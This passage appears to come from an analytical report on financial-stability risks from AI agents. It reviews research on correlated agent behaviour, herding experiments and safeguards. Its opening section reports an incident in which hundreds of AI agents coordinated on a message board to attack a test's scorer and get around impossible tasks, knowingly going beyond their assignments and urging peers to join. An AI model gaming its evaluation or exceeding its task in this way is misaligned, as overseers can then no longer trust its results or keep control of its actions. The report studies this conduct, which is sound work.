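The attack grew out of that effort. Early on July 11, one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face and another confirmed it. Until then, about 20 percent of the agents on the board had taken part, but the share rose to over 90 percent as hundreds dropped other projects to join. METR bases the higher figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, and notes that some may have taken part only briefly.

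A fixed response rule based on what the agents were doing on July 9 would have missed the switch two days later.

### Was it the model, the task or the messages?

The task gave many agents the same motive. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and an agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for a way around the scoring. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

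A motive of this kind explains what the agents wanted, but not why so many acted within hours of each other. The messages explain the timing, because everyone on the board learned of the first success from them. Messages also changed individual decisions. One agent with a large remaining budget was reluctant to end its run for an experiment that would help the others, but agreed after they urged it to. Messages could also persuade an agent not to act. When another agent proposed emailing an outside researcher, one of its peers objected on ethical grounds and it dropped the idea.

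The shared model's role is harder to assess. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. These shares don't show whether the internal model was especially prone to join, because METR doesn't report what share of all the agents launched ran on it. If that share was also 95 percent, agents on the internal model were no more likely to join than agents on Sol.

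A habit can spread among agents on one model through independent invention and through copying. Redwood Research describes an agent that set up a personal mailbox on the board, and a second that had the same idea about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first. Later, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox and deliberately copied the idea. The second agent's mailbox could easily have resulted from similar models working on similar problems, but the third agent got the idea from reading the board.

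Sharing a model may also have made the agents' messages more effective. METR found that agents often understood posts that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, the two explanations overlap, since one copy's message would be unusually easy for another to understand and act on.

METR's records cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show how the others behaved. Rough arithmetic suggests that an impossible task wasn't enough by itself. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and 30 percent had impossible tasks, then at least 6,000 did, and the board's 1,200 users could be at most a fifth of those. But the other agents with impossible tasks may have had smaller budgets or run on other models, so this is weak evidence that the messages changed the agents' behavior.

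Even agents on the board didn't all make the same decision. One concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Others recognized that the attack was outside their task but usually carried on. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent cited both the impossible task and its peers' behavior, and it might have stopped if either reason had been absent.

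The task probably explains the goal, and the messages explain how the attack drew in so many agents so quickly. The shared model may have made the agents more willing to cooperate, but an OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings. METR did not investigate whether that training contributed. The findings also depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which METR used to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR found errors in the model's work and didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully.

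To separate the causes, researchers would have to repeat the test and change one thing at a time, for example by closing the board, mixing in unrelated models or giving every agent a solvable task. Nagaraj and Lee likewise suggest deliberately changing which agents can contact each other. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR couldn't query it.

The incident also can't supply the probability of 0.1 or the correlation for a payment system. OpenAI's agents had similar goals and no rival owners, whereas the agents of A, B and C work for firms with conflicting interests, so they have less reason to make sacrifices for one another. They could still all hold back payments, because each agent can do that without cooperating with the others.

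## Measuring how alike AI agents act under stress

An analyst can give agents the same invented situations and compare their actions to estimate how closely their decisions move together, without waiting for a crisis. A direct comparison is misleading because competent agents will act alike whenever the facts clearly favor one action. Ross and colleagues therefore remove the part of each action that the facts justify and correlate the rest.

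Suppose the agents of A and B trade a security in four scenarios. The gap is the security's fair value minus its price, so a positive gap is a reason to buy. Negative orders are sales.

| Gap | A's order | B's order | A's residual | B's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −17 | −18 | 3 | 2 |
| −10 | −13 | −13 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −3 | 1 |
| 20 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

For each agent, the analyst fits a straight line that predicts the order from the gap. Here both lines predict an order equal to the gap, and the residual is the actual order minus that prediction. The agents' orders have a correlation of 0.99, but their residuals have a correlation of only 0.53. Four scenarios are far too few for a real estimate.

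The result depends on which facts the analyst includes. If the line is based only on the gap, the residual includes sensible responses to anything else, such as a rise in volatility. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that residuals can include well-reasoned behavior, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the agents share errors.

A contagion model must also include the agents' common response to the facts, which the analyst removed when measuring the correlation of the residuals. Prices fall when many agents sell at once, even if each has a good reason to sell. The analyst can enter the common response as a response rule, then add residuals with the measured correlation.

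For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hold back a payment, the analyst can count. If each agent holds back in a share p of cases, and two agents both hold back in a share b, their correlation is

ρ = (b − p²)/(p(1 − p))

With p at 10 percent and b at 5 percent, ρ is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44. This value includes the agents' common response to the facts. To remove it, the analyst has to compare decisions across scenarios in which the relevant facts are the same.

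### Seven models in 64 trading scenarios

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the model's response to the gap, and correlated the residuals between models for all 21 pairs.

A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021. Averaging more models could not reduce this below 0.010, the floor in the variance formula. Dividing the floor by the variance gives a correlation of about 0.48, the same value Kohli's simulation uses for models from different providers.

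Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, where capability means scores on general tests that did not measure trading skill. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies doesn't address the main cause of the correlation.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though the text reports seven. If the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company. The pairs aren't independent observations either, since each model appears in six of them. The correlation for any one pair is also imprecise, since a value of 0.48 measured on 64 scenarios has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.65.

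Averaging five answers probably raised the correlation too, because it reduces the random variation between answers. Suppose each model's residual has a part common to all models with variance 1, a part specific to that model with variance 1, and random variation between answers with variance 2. Averages of five answers then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1 + 0.4), or 0.42, while single answers have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 0.25. A deployed agent may well act on a single answer.

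A higher correlation doesn't always mean a higher floor, because the floor is the correlation times the variance. If better models raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor would fall from 0.009 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues recognize this possibility, but they report the floor for the whole group of models, which can't show whether the change in correlation or the change in variance has the larger effect.

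Research outside finance also links capability to agreement. Ross and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, who found that models agree more in their errors as they become more capable. They also cite a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found roughly 60 percent agreement on incorrect answers and attributed it to shared architectures (similar internal designs). With so many models, that study could detect such an effect much better than a comparison of 21 pairs.

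The 60 percent can't serve as ρ because it leaves out how often both models are wrong at once. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60 percent of the time. They give the same wrong answer to 0.6 percent of all questions if their mistakes are independent, and to 6 percent if they always fail on the same questions.

### When the shared information is false

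In the simulated market where false commentary made price errors five to seven times as large, Ross and colleagues mixed traders built on one model with traders who bought and sold at random. The baseline market had only the random traders. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value moved from 100 to 120 and then to 90.

The increase in errors is based on three runs per condition. The commentary instructed the traders to use its lower estimate of the asset's value, so the test measured obedience to text as well as judgment. Every market used a single model, so the test can't show whether a mixture of models would have coped better.

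The paper's theory suggests that a mixture of models would help only partly. It splits the residual variance into a part m shared by agents on the same model, a part s shared by all agents because of their circumstances, and a part o specific to each agent. The correlation between two agents is then (m + s)/(m + s + o) if they are on the same model and s/(m + s + o) if they are on different models.

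| Conditions (with m = 0.2 and o = 0.3) | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, s = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Everyone reads one alarming report, s = 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With these invented numbers, using different models lowers the correlation by 0.20 on a calm day but by only 0.08 during the alarm. An analyst who measured the benefit of variety only on calm days would overestimate the benefit during an alarm. The calculation assumes that different models react to the report in the same way, which the experiment didn't test directly.

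### Identical agents that make different decisions

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, used a game closer to a bank run. Thirty of a fund's fifty investors choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1, and staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number of others who redeem. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each redemption hurts those who stay. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, 1 if twenty do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria when θ is between 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range it is best to redeem whatever the others do, and above it, to stay.

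The first set of investors used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each investor kept a score for each action and moved it a tenth of the way toward every new payoff, over 500,000 rounds. When the fund always paid, all thirty switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56. In a second version, the fund paid investors who stayed the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same, but the investors now redeemed together even when θ was well above 0.77.

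The cause was how the agents learned. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row would cut an agent's score for staying from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The agent would then stay only occasionally, and less often as training went on, so it would have little chance to correct that low score. Although the agents didn't share a model, they ended up acting alike because they used the same learning rule and learned from the same fund's defaults.

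The second set was thirty separate copies of DeepSeek's language model R1-0528, all given the same prompt at the setting that minimizes randomness. They agreed when θ was very low or high, but in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, they calculated the payoffs correctly but differed in what they expected the other investors to do. Copies that expected the others to choose the better outcome stayed, while copies that expected caution, or thought either choice equally likely, redeemed.

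Identical agents can disagree in this way and still have a high correlation overall. Suppose θ is equally likely to be low, middling or high. All the agents redeem when it is low, a randomly chosen half redeem when it is middling, and none redeem when it is high. Each agent then redeems half the time, and any two both redeem about 41.7 percent of the time, so ρ is (0.417 − 0.25)/0.25, or 0.67. Within the middle range alone, ρ is zero. An analyst who takes a correlation from an experiment therefore has to check whether it includes the effect of the fundamentals.

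Anand and colleagues also gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. The copies now all reasoned the same way, redeeming if their estimate was below a cutoff, which is about 0.57 in theory. At θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, sixteen redeemed and fourteen stayed, entirely because their estimates differed. With errors of up to 0.01, every estimate would have been below the theoretical cutoff, so all thirty should have redeemed.

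The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, presents private information as a possible remedy for the models' poor coordination. Private information does make the models more predictable, but if the private estimates are nearly identical, it can also make all the agents run at once, so better coordination isn't necessarily safer.

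The language-model results come from one model and three rounds of testing. They also depended on wording, since fewer copies redeemed when the team described the same game without mentioning a fund.

### Traders that ignore the crowd until told to maximize profit

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino with language models in place of the 32 finance professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth 0 or 100. Each trader can see earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow the earlier trades.

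On average, the four models tested followed their private signals in 61 percent of decisions in one version of the experiment and 97 percent in another, compared with 46 and 51 percent for the professionals. Some of the professionals herded, but none of the models did. The models differed widely in the first version, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its signal in 37 percent of decisions and Llama 3 in 98 percent.

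Ignoring the crowd was sometimes a mistake. In the second version, the price did not fully reflect the information in earlier trades. After four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad. With the earlier trades factored in, those values would have been 96 and 83, so buying was better either way.

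In slides from June 2026, Hansen and Lee report that when they gave agents guidance on making optimal decisions, the share of decisions in which agents traded the same way whatever their signal rose from zero to 59 percent. Most of this was profitable herding. The average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95, partly because the agents faced more situations in which following others was profitable. A trading firm would have an obvious reason to give its agents such guidance, so the low rate of herding without it is weak evidence of how deployed agents would behave.

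The models also shared some habits with people. They followed their signals in almost 99 percent of decisions when green was the good signal and red the bad one. When the colors were reversed, they followed their signals in 51 percent of decisions and traded against both possible signals in 25 percent.

In *AI and Financial Stability*, a conference response to the paper, Liu points out that almost all the information available to AI is public. Sharing information can make trades much more correlated. If two traders each follow their own signal, and each signal is right 70 percent of the time, their trades have a correlation of 0.16. If both follow the same signal, the correlation is 1. Neither pair is herding, so agents that herd less than people can still trade more alike. Liu also notes that the human results predate 2009 and asks whether the professionals who help train AI models might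 have taught them not to herd.

### Agreement that appears only under stress

Agents that disagree on ordinary days may still interpret a crisis similarly. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) distinguish similar forecasts from similar representations, which are the features a model computes from what it observes.

Suppose two agents both reduce the market to a trend and a level of fear. The first forecasts the trend minus five times the fear, and the second forecasts minus the trend minus four times the fear. With a trend of 1 and no fear, their forecasts are 1 and −1, so one buys and the other sells. When fear rises to 2, both forecast −9 and both sell. A third agent that represented only the trend and followed it would still buy.

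Two agents with similar representations can still make different forecasts, because one could give fear a negative weight and the other a positive one. Qiu and Han derive a limit on how far two forecasts can differ, based on the distance between the representations and the difference in the weights. They hypothesize that similar representations reduce disagreement under stress even when forecasts look varied in calm markets.

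The April 2026 draft proposes comparing two groups of simulated agents whose average forecast distances differ by less than 5 percent but whose representations differ substantially. Both groups would go through a calm phase and then a series of large shocks. The draft reports no results from this test, and its agents are much simpler than language models.

The draft is still useful for deciding which scenarios to test. If an analyst uses only recent market conditions, stressful ones will have little influence on the result. Qiu and Han suggest giving stressful conditions extra weight or adding extreme ones. Measuring representations directly would require access to a model's internals, which firms that rent a model usually don't have.

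### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | Agents | Information | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, scenarios | Seven different models | Shared | Residual correlation of about 0.48 |
| Ross and colleagues, market | Copies of one model | Shared commentary, false | Price errors five to seven times the baseline |
| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | Separately trained | Shared, with default risk | Redeemed together too often |
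| Anand and colleagues, language model | Copies of one model | Shared, accurate | Split when both outcomes were possible |
| Anand and colleagues, language model | Copies of one model | Private estimates | Used the same kind of cutoff |
| Hansen and Lee | Four different models | Private signals and past trades | Mostly followed their own signals |

Whether agents share a model explains surprisingly little of this pattern. Different models had correlated residuals in the trading scenarios, while copies of one model disagreed about whether to redeem. This is probably because the two settings called for different kinds of decision. In the trading scenarios, agents could respond to the same prices and opinions without considering what other traders would do. In the middle range of the redemption game, the best choice depended on what the others would do, and the prompt gave no reason to expect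 one outcome over the other.

Repetition also affects how agents act. DeepSeek's model made each redemption decision once, so it had no losses to learn from. The Q-learning agents repeated theirs hundreds of thousands of times and became too cautious. A firm's agent might fall between the two if it remembers past crises or its supplier retrains it on them.

Whether agreement among agents does harm depends largely on whether their information is accurate. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually traded near an asset's fundamental value and ended with more similar portfolios than people did. Because the market had good information, this similarity helped keep prices close to that value. According to *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models also act on their stated expectations more directly than people do, so a false belief they shared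 would be more likely to lead them to make the same trade.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the reassuring results. It placed language models in a six-agent market for fifty periods and found that different models behaved very differently. It suggests that earlier experiments may have looked stable because they used too little variety, and that a new type of agent could make a market more volatile if the others adapt to it.

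### Which numbers can enter a contagion model today

An analyst could use the correlation of 0.48 as one value in a range. In the three-firm example, this correlation raises the chance that all three agents hold back payments from 0.1 percent to about 4.9 percent if they make the same decision together 48 percent of the time and decide independently otherwise. The chance is about 2.8 percent if they instead hold back with one fixed probability in some situations and never in others. Both figures assume that a correlation measured on trade sizes also applies to payments, which none of these studies tested.

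The redemption experiments provide rough response rules. An analyst could let Q-learning investors redeem until θ is well above 0.77, or let half of the language-model investors redeem in the middle range, and compare the losses. The five- to sevenfold rise in price errors is harder to use, because it depends on how strongly orders moved prices in that simulated market. The increase from zero to 59 percent after a change of instructions is more useful as a reason to test several prompts than as an estimate of how often agents will follow one another.

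Suppliers have since released newer versions of many of these language models. If correlation keeps rising with capability, current models may act more alike than those tested, but extrapolating from seven models is little better than guessing. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) identifies 80 studies that tested trading agents and counted their actions toward the results, so there are many systems to compare. But published results for separate agents can't replace a common test, because agents tested on different data provide no pairs of decisions to correlate, and only 47 of the studies reported explicit transaction costs.

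These experiments also don't measure the residual correlation between agents that share a model but work for firms with different accounts and instructions, or how that correlation changes when the same agents move from calm conditions to a payment crisis.

Above all, none of these studies measures correlation among deployed agents during a real crisis. Hansen and Lee say adoption is at an early stage and its effects on whole markets have yet to appear. To measure the correlation when a crisis comes, an analyst would need records of what each agent read, what it did and when, and which model version it used.

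Even complete records from one crisis would leave much uncertainty. If fifty agents read the same alarming report and all stop paying, the analyst has fifty decisions but only one observation of how they respond. A correlation of 0.48 estimated from ten separate episodes would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.85, and adding more agents to each episode would barely narrow it.

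## Choosing safeguards from the results

The safeguard an analyst recommends depends largely on which model they ran. Suppose A loses 36 and default destroys 20 percent of a firm's assets, so that B defaults too and C loses 7.04. In a fixed-link model, the obvious remedy is a larger buffer, since another 3.8 in cash would let B pay C in full. An exposure limit would also work. If no firm could lend another more than its own buffer, B would lend A only 15 and keep the other 15 in cash, so it could lose the whole loan and still pay C. In a large network, a regulator could also split the firms into separate groups to limit how far one failure spreads.

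When the model includes due dates, B's problem is a shortage of cash between noon and evening. More net worth helps only if B holds it in cash, so an afternoon loan is probably cheaper. Netting helps when the payments are due at the same time.

If firms in the model sell in response to losses, the analyst looks for ways to prevent or slow the selling. A trading halt stops it for a while, and staggered rules make firms sell at different times. A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, can lend a firm cash so that it doesn't have to sell.

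When firms share a model, the results point to diversity as a safeguard, through either different suppliers or different decision rules. In the earlier example with fifty firms, a small rise in the danger score did not make every firm hold back at once because their decision boundaries varied. Each firm could set its own boundary without changing supplier.

### When a safeguard for one channel makes another worse

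When C and B called in their loans, A had to sell 15 of a thinly traded security, and the lower price hurt C. A trading halt would spare C that loss, but A couldn't raise the 15 during the halt, so B would pay C only 5 of the 20 it owes.

Switching off faulty AI agents has a similar drawback. If a regulator shut down the agents of A, B and C to stop a bad update, and no staff could take over, all 60 of the firms' payments would stop, just as in a panic. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the consortium, a group of outside experts, worried that kill switches could disrupt critical functions.

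Farmer and colleagues found in simulations that capital requirements can backfire if banks sell assets to keep their buffers intact. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) sets a goal of moving toward a single buffer that regulators can release in a crisis. Banks could then use the capital to absorb losses.

The same report has evidence for staggering sales. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold UK government bonds so quickly that the market stopped working properly and the Bank had to intervene. In 2026, after war began in the Middle East, hedge funds sold about twice as much by value, but over a month instead of a week, and the market kept working. The 2022 sales were therefore about twice as fast by value, and they were more than three times as fast when measured by the interest-rate risk buyers had to take on. Speed can't explain the whole difference,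 because some hedge funds were also buying in 2026 and regulators had made parts of the market more resilient since 2022.

### Kohli's test of safeguards for AI advisers

Kohli's October 2026 simulation compares several safeguards in the same market of AI investment advisers. Each client has an agent that divides money between cash and 20 shares. The shares' underlying returns come from random blocks of real daily returns for 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022.

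An agent updates its preferred portfolio when its client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. A separate risk check runs every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target and cut risky holdings when prices become more volatile. Thirty percent have a drawdown rule that halves those holdings once the client's losses from the peak exceed 15 percent. The agents' orders then move prices, and the effect grows with the square root of the orders the market hasn't yet absorbed.

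Kohli took the suppliers' market shares and the correlation of 0.48 between models from outside sources. He assumed that 40 percent of the variation in agents' views reflects the client's own circumstances, and he set trading so that portfolios turn over about once a year. Nobody knows how much of the market such agents will manage, so he tried shares from 1 to 15 percent, with 5 percent as the baseline.

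His main result is the tail loss, the size of five-day market fall that the agents' own trading exceeds in only 1 percent of five-day periods. This loss was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. It did not rise when fewer suppliers served the agents.

Automation mattered more. Kohli compared the AI advisers with a traditional robo-adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client monthly, on staggered dates. The AI advisers' tail loss was 1.47 to 1.90 times the robo-adviser's, depending on their market share. These estimates are imprecise. The baseline ratio, for example, was 1.82 plus or minus 0.79.

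He then tested safeguards one at a time and in combination, with the same clients, views and underlying returns each time.

| Safeguard | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Give agents different risk-rule settings | −52% (±6) |
| Cap agents' trading on days when it surges | −35% (±4) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

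The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and it cut the tail loss by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. With the other two measures in place, the cap applied on only 0.7 percent of days.

Having more suppliers made no difference because agents' views mostly lead them to move money between shares. An agent that prefers one company to another sells shares in the second to buy shares in the first, which leaves the overall market about where it was. An agent following a risk rule instead sells all its shares at once.

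Varied views can even make such a sale worse. Suppose shared views have left a backlog of 4 buy orders in one share and 4 sell orders in another, so the square-root rule puts their prices 2 above and 2 below normal. If the agents' risk rules together then sell 1 of each, the backlogs become 3 and −5, the prices move to +1.73 and −2.24, and the average price falls by about 0.25. If varied views had left no backlog, the same sales would lower both prices by 1. In Kohli's runs with agents that acted strongly on their views, more personal advice reduced crowding in particular shares by 15 percent but raised the market-wide tail loss by 17 percent.

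The best safeguard also depended on the risk rule. When all agents used volatility targets, giving them different settings cut the tail loss by 65 percent, while slower trading cut it by 19 percent. When all used drawdown rules, different settings cut it by only 8 percent, which could be chance, while slower trading cut it by 34 percent. A regulator would therefore need to know which rules advisers use before choosing between the two measures.

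This is one independent researcher's simulation. Kohli discloses that Claude, an AI model, helped him develop the software and draft the paper, and he has released the code for others to check. More importantly, part of the result follows from the design. His risk rules work the same way whichever company supplies the model, so changing supplier can't change when an agent sells. If the AI model itself decided when to sell, using a mix of suppliers could matter much more.

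### Why Nagaraj and Lee recommend something else

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators have to limit dependence on any one model before problems occur, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk. Kohli replies that prevention should target synchronized rules rather than the choice of model alone. The two papers disagree mainly about the common cause. Nagaraj and Lee identify it as a fault in the model, which harms every agent that uses it, while Kohli mostly blames the risk rules.

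The two models also add up damage differently. In Kohli's market, one agent's purchase can offset another's sale, but in Nagaraj and Lee's model harm never cancels. If fifty firms each pay a forged invoice, all fifty losses count toward the total.

With the example numbers, the average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases was 0.75 when all agents shared a model. If the agents were split equally among ten models, each with its own independent 3 percent chance of a fault, that average would fall to about 0.32. If one fault hit all ten models at once, the average would stay at 0.75.

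Kohli gets consistent results when he models a fault directly by making agents too pessimistic for five days. When the error affected only the largest supplier, which served about 80 percent of agents, the market fell by 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when it affected one of ten equal suppliers. When it affected every supplier, the market fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 percent, regardless of how many suppliers there were. In the concentrated market, the three measures on automation roughly halved the fall caused by an error at every supplier, from 1.22 to 0.64 percent.

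The remaining disagreement is about whether a safeguard can act in time. Nagaraj and Lee assume that some harm is irreversible and that no review can intercept the action that causes it. In Kohli's market, the effect of a sale on the price fades, so slowing or capping sales can help. Each assumption is reasonable for some actions. If A's agent sends money to a fraudster, A may never get it back, but if the agent delays paying B, it can pay an hour later. An analyst should therefore list what the agents can do and recommend prevention for actions that nobody can undo. Using different suppliers would help against separate faults, and adding variety in settings would help against simultaneous selling.

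### What the Bank of England began in 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In her April letter to Parliament, Breeden described plans to simulate the conditions under which AI trading agents might herd. The work could also explore whether the goals that firms give their agents should take account of public policy.

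The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched such a simulation in June with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a comparison between asset managers that follow fixed rules and ones that use language models. A project outline with the same title lists testing interventions as one of its aims. The comparison could show how much it matters that Kohli's agents follow rules.

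Later that month, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, suggested exploring whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England reported in July that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support and other lower-risk tasks, so there may still be time to test such safeguards before markets need them.

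In a further warning from the Bank of England in November, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could collude and could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's latest assessment also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

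The Bank's advice on suppliers is closer to Nagaraj and Lee's. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, after outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, the Bank said financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. That is sensible protection against an outage, but Kohli's results suggest it would do little about simultaneous selling.

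International bodies have mostly addressed how individual firms use AI. The Bank of England notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, was consulting in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. The Bank also cites the IMF's concern that AI systems are probabilistic while payment systems need predictable outcomes.

### Reporting the analysis one assumption at a time

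The choice of model can determine which safeguard an analyst recommends, so readers need to see how much each assumption changes the result. The analyst can start with fixed links, then add falling prices, due dates, reactions and shared decisions, and publish the result at every step.

Suppose A's agent pays forged invoices totaling 10. A holds its remaining 30 in the thinly traded security, while C holds 5 in the security and 10 in cash. Each 1 of the security sold lowers its price by 1 percent of the starting price. For simplicity, sellers receive the price from just before their sale, and a firm that defaults owes 5 in fees, due later.

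| Step | Assumption added | Total loss | Payments late | Safeguard to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed links | All debts clear at once at full asset values | 10 | 0 | Larger buffer at A |
| Prices | A must sell 20 of the security to pay B | 13 | 0 | Central bank loan to A |
| Time | C pays in the morning, B at noon, A in the evening | 13 | 15 | Afternoon loan to B |
| Reactions | A creditor declares a default as soon as a payment is late | 18 | 15 | Grace period until evening |
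| Shared decisions | All three agents hold back payments until the next day | 28 | 60 | Different decision rules |

At the second step, A's sale lowers the price by 20 percent, so A loses 2 on the 10 it keeps and C loses 1 on its 5. Time adds no loss by itself but makes B late, and under the fourth assumption that delay counts as a default. At the last step, all three firms default, though they can all pay the next day.

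The last row assumes that the agents hold back together, so the analyst has to report separately how likely that is. Each row should also include the source of its assumption. The due dates may come from contracts, the price effect from trading data, and the shared decision from an experiment or a guess.

The amount each assumption adds to the losses depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. The default rule added 5 at the fourth step, but removing it from the final model would save 15, because a grace period would then prevent three defaults instead of one. Had the analyst added the rule before the due dates, it would have added nothing, since no payment was late. The analyst should therefore also run the full model with each assumption removed in turn, and then with each proposed safeguard. A trading halt, for example, might avoid the loss of 3 from falling prices, but A would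 then be unable to pay B that evening.
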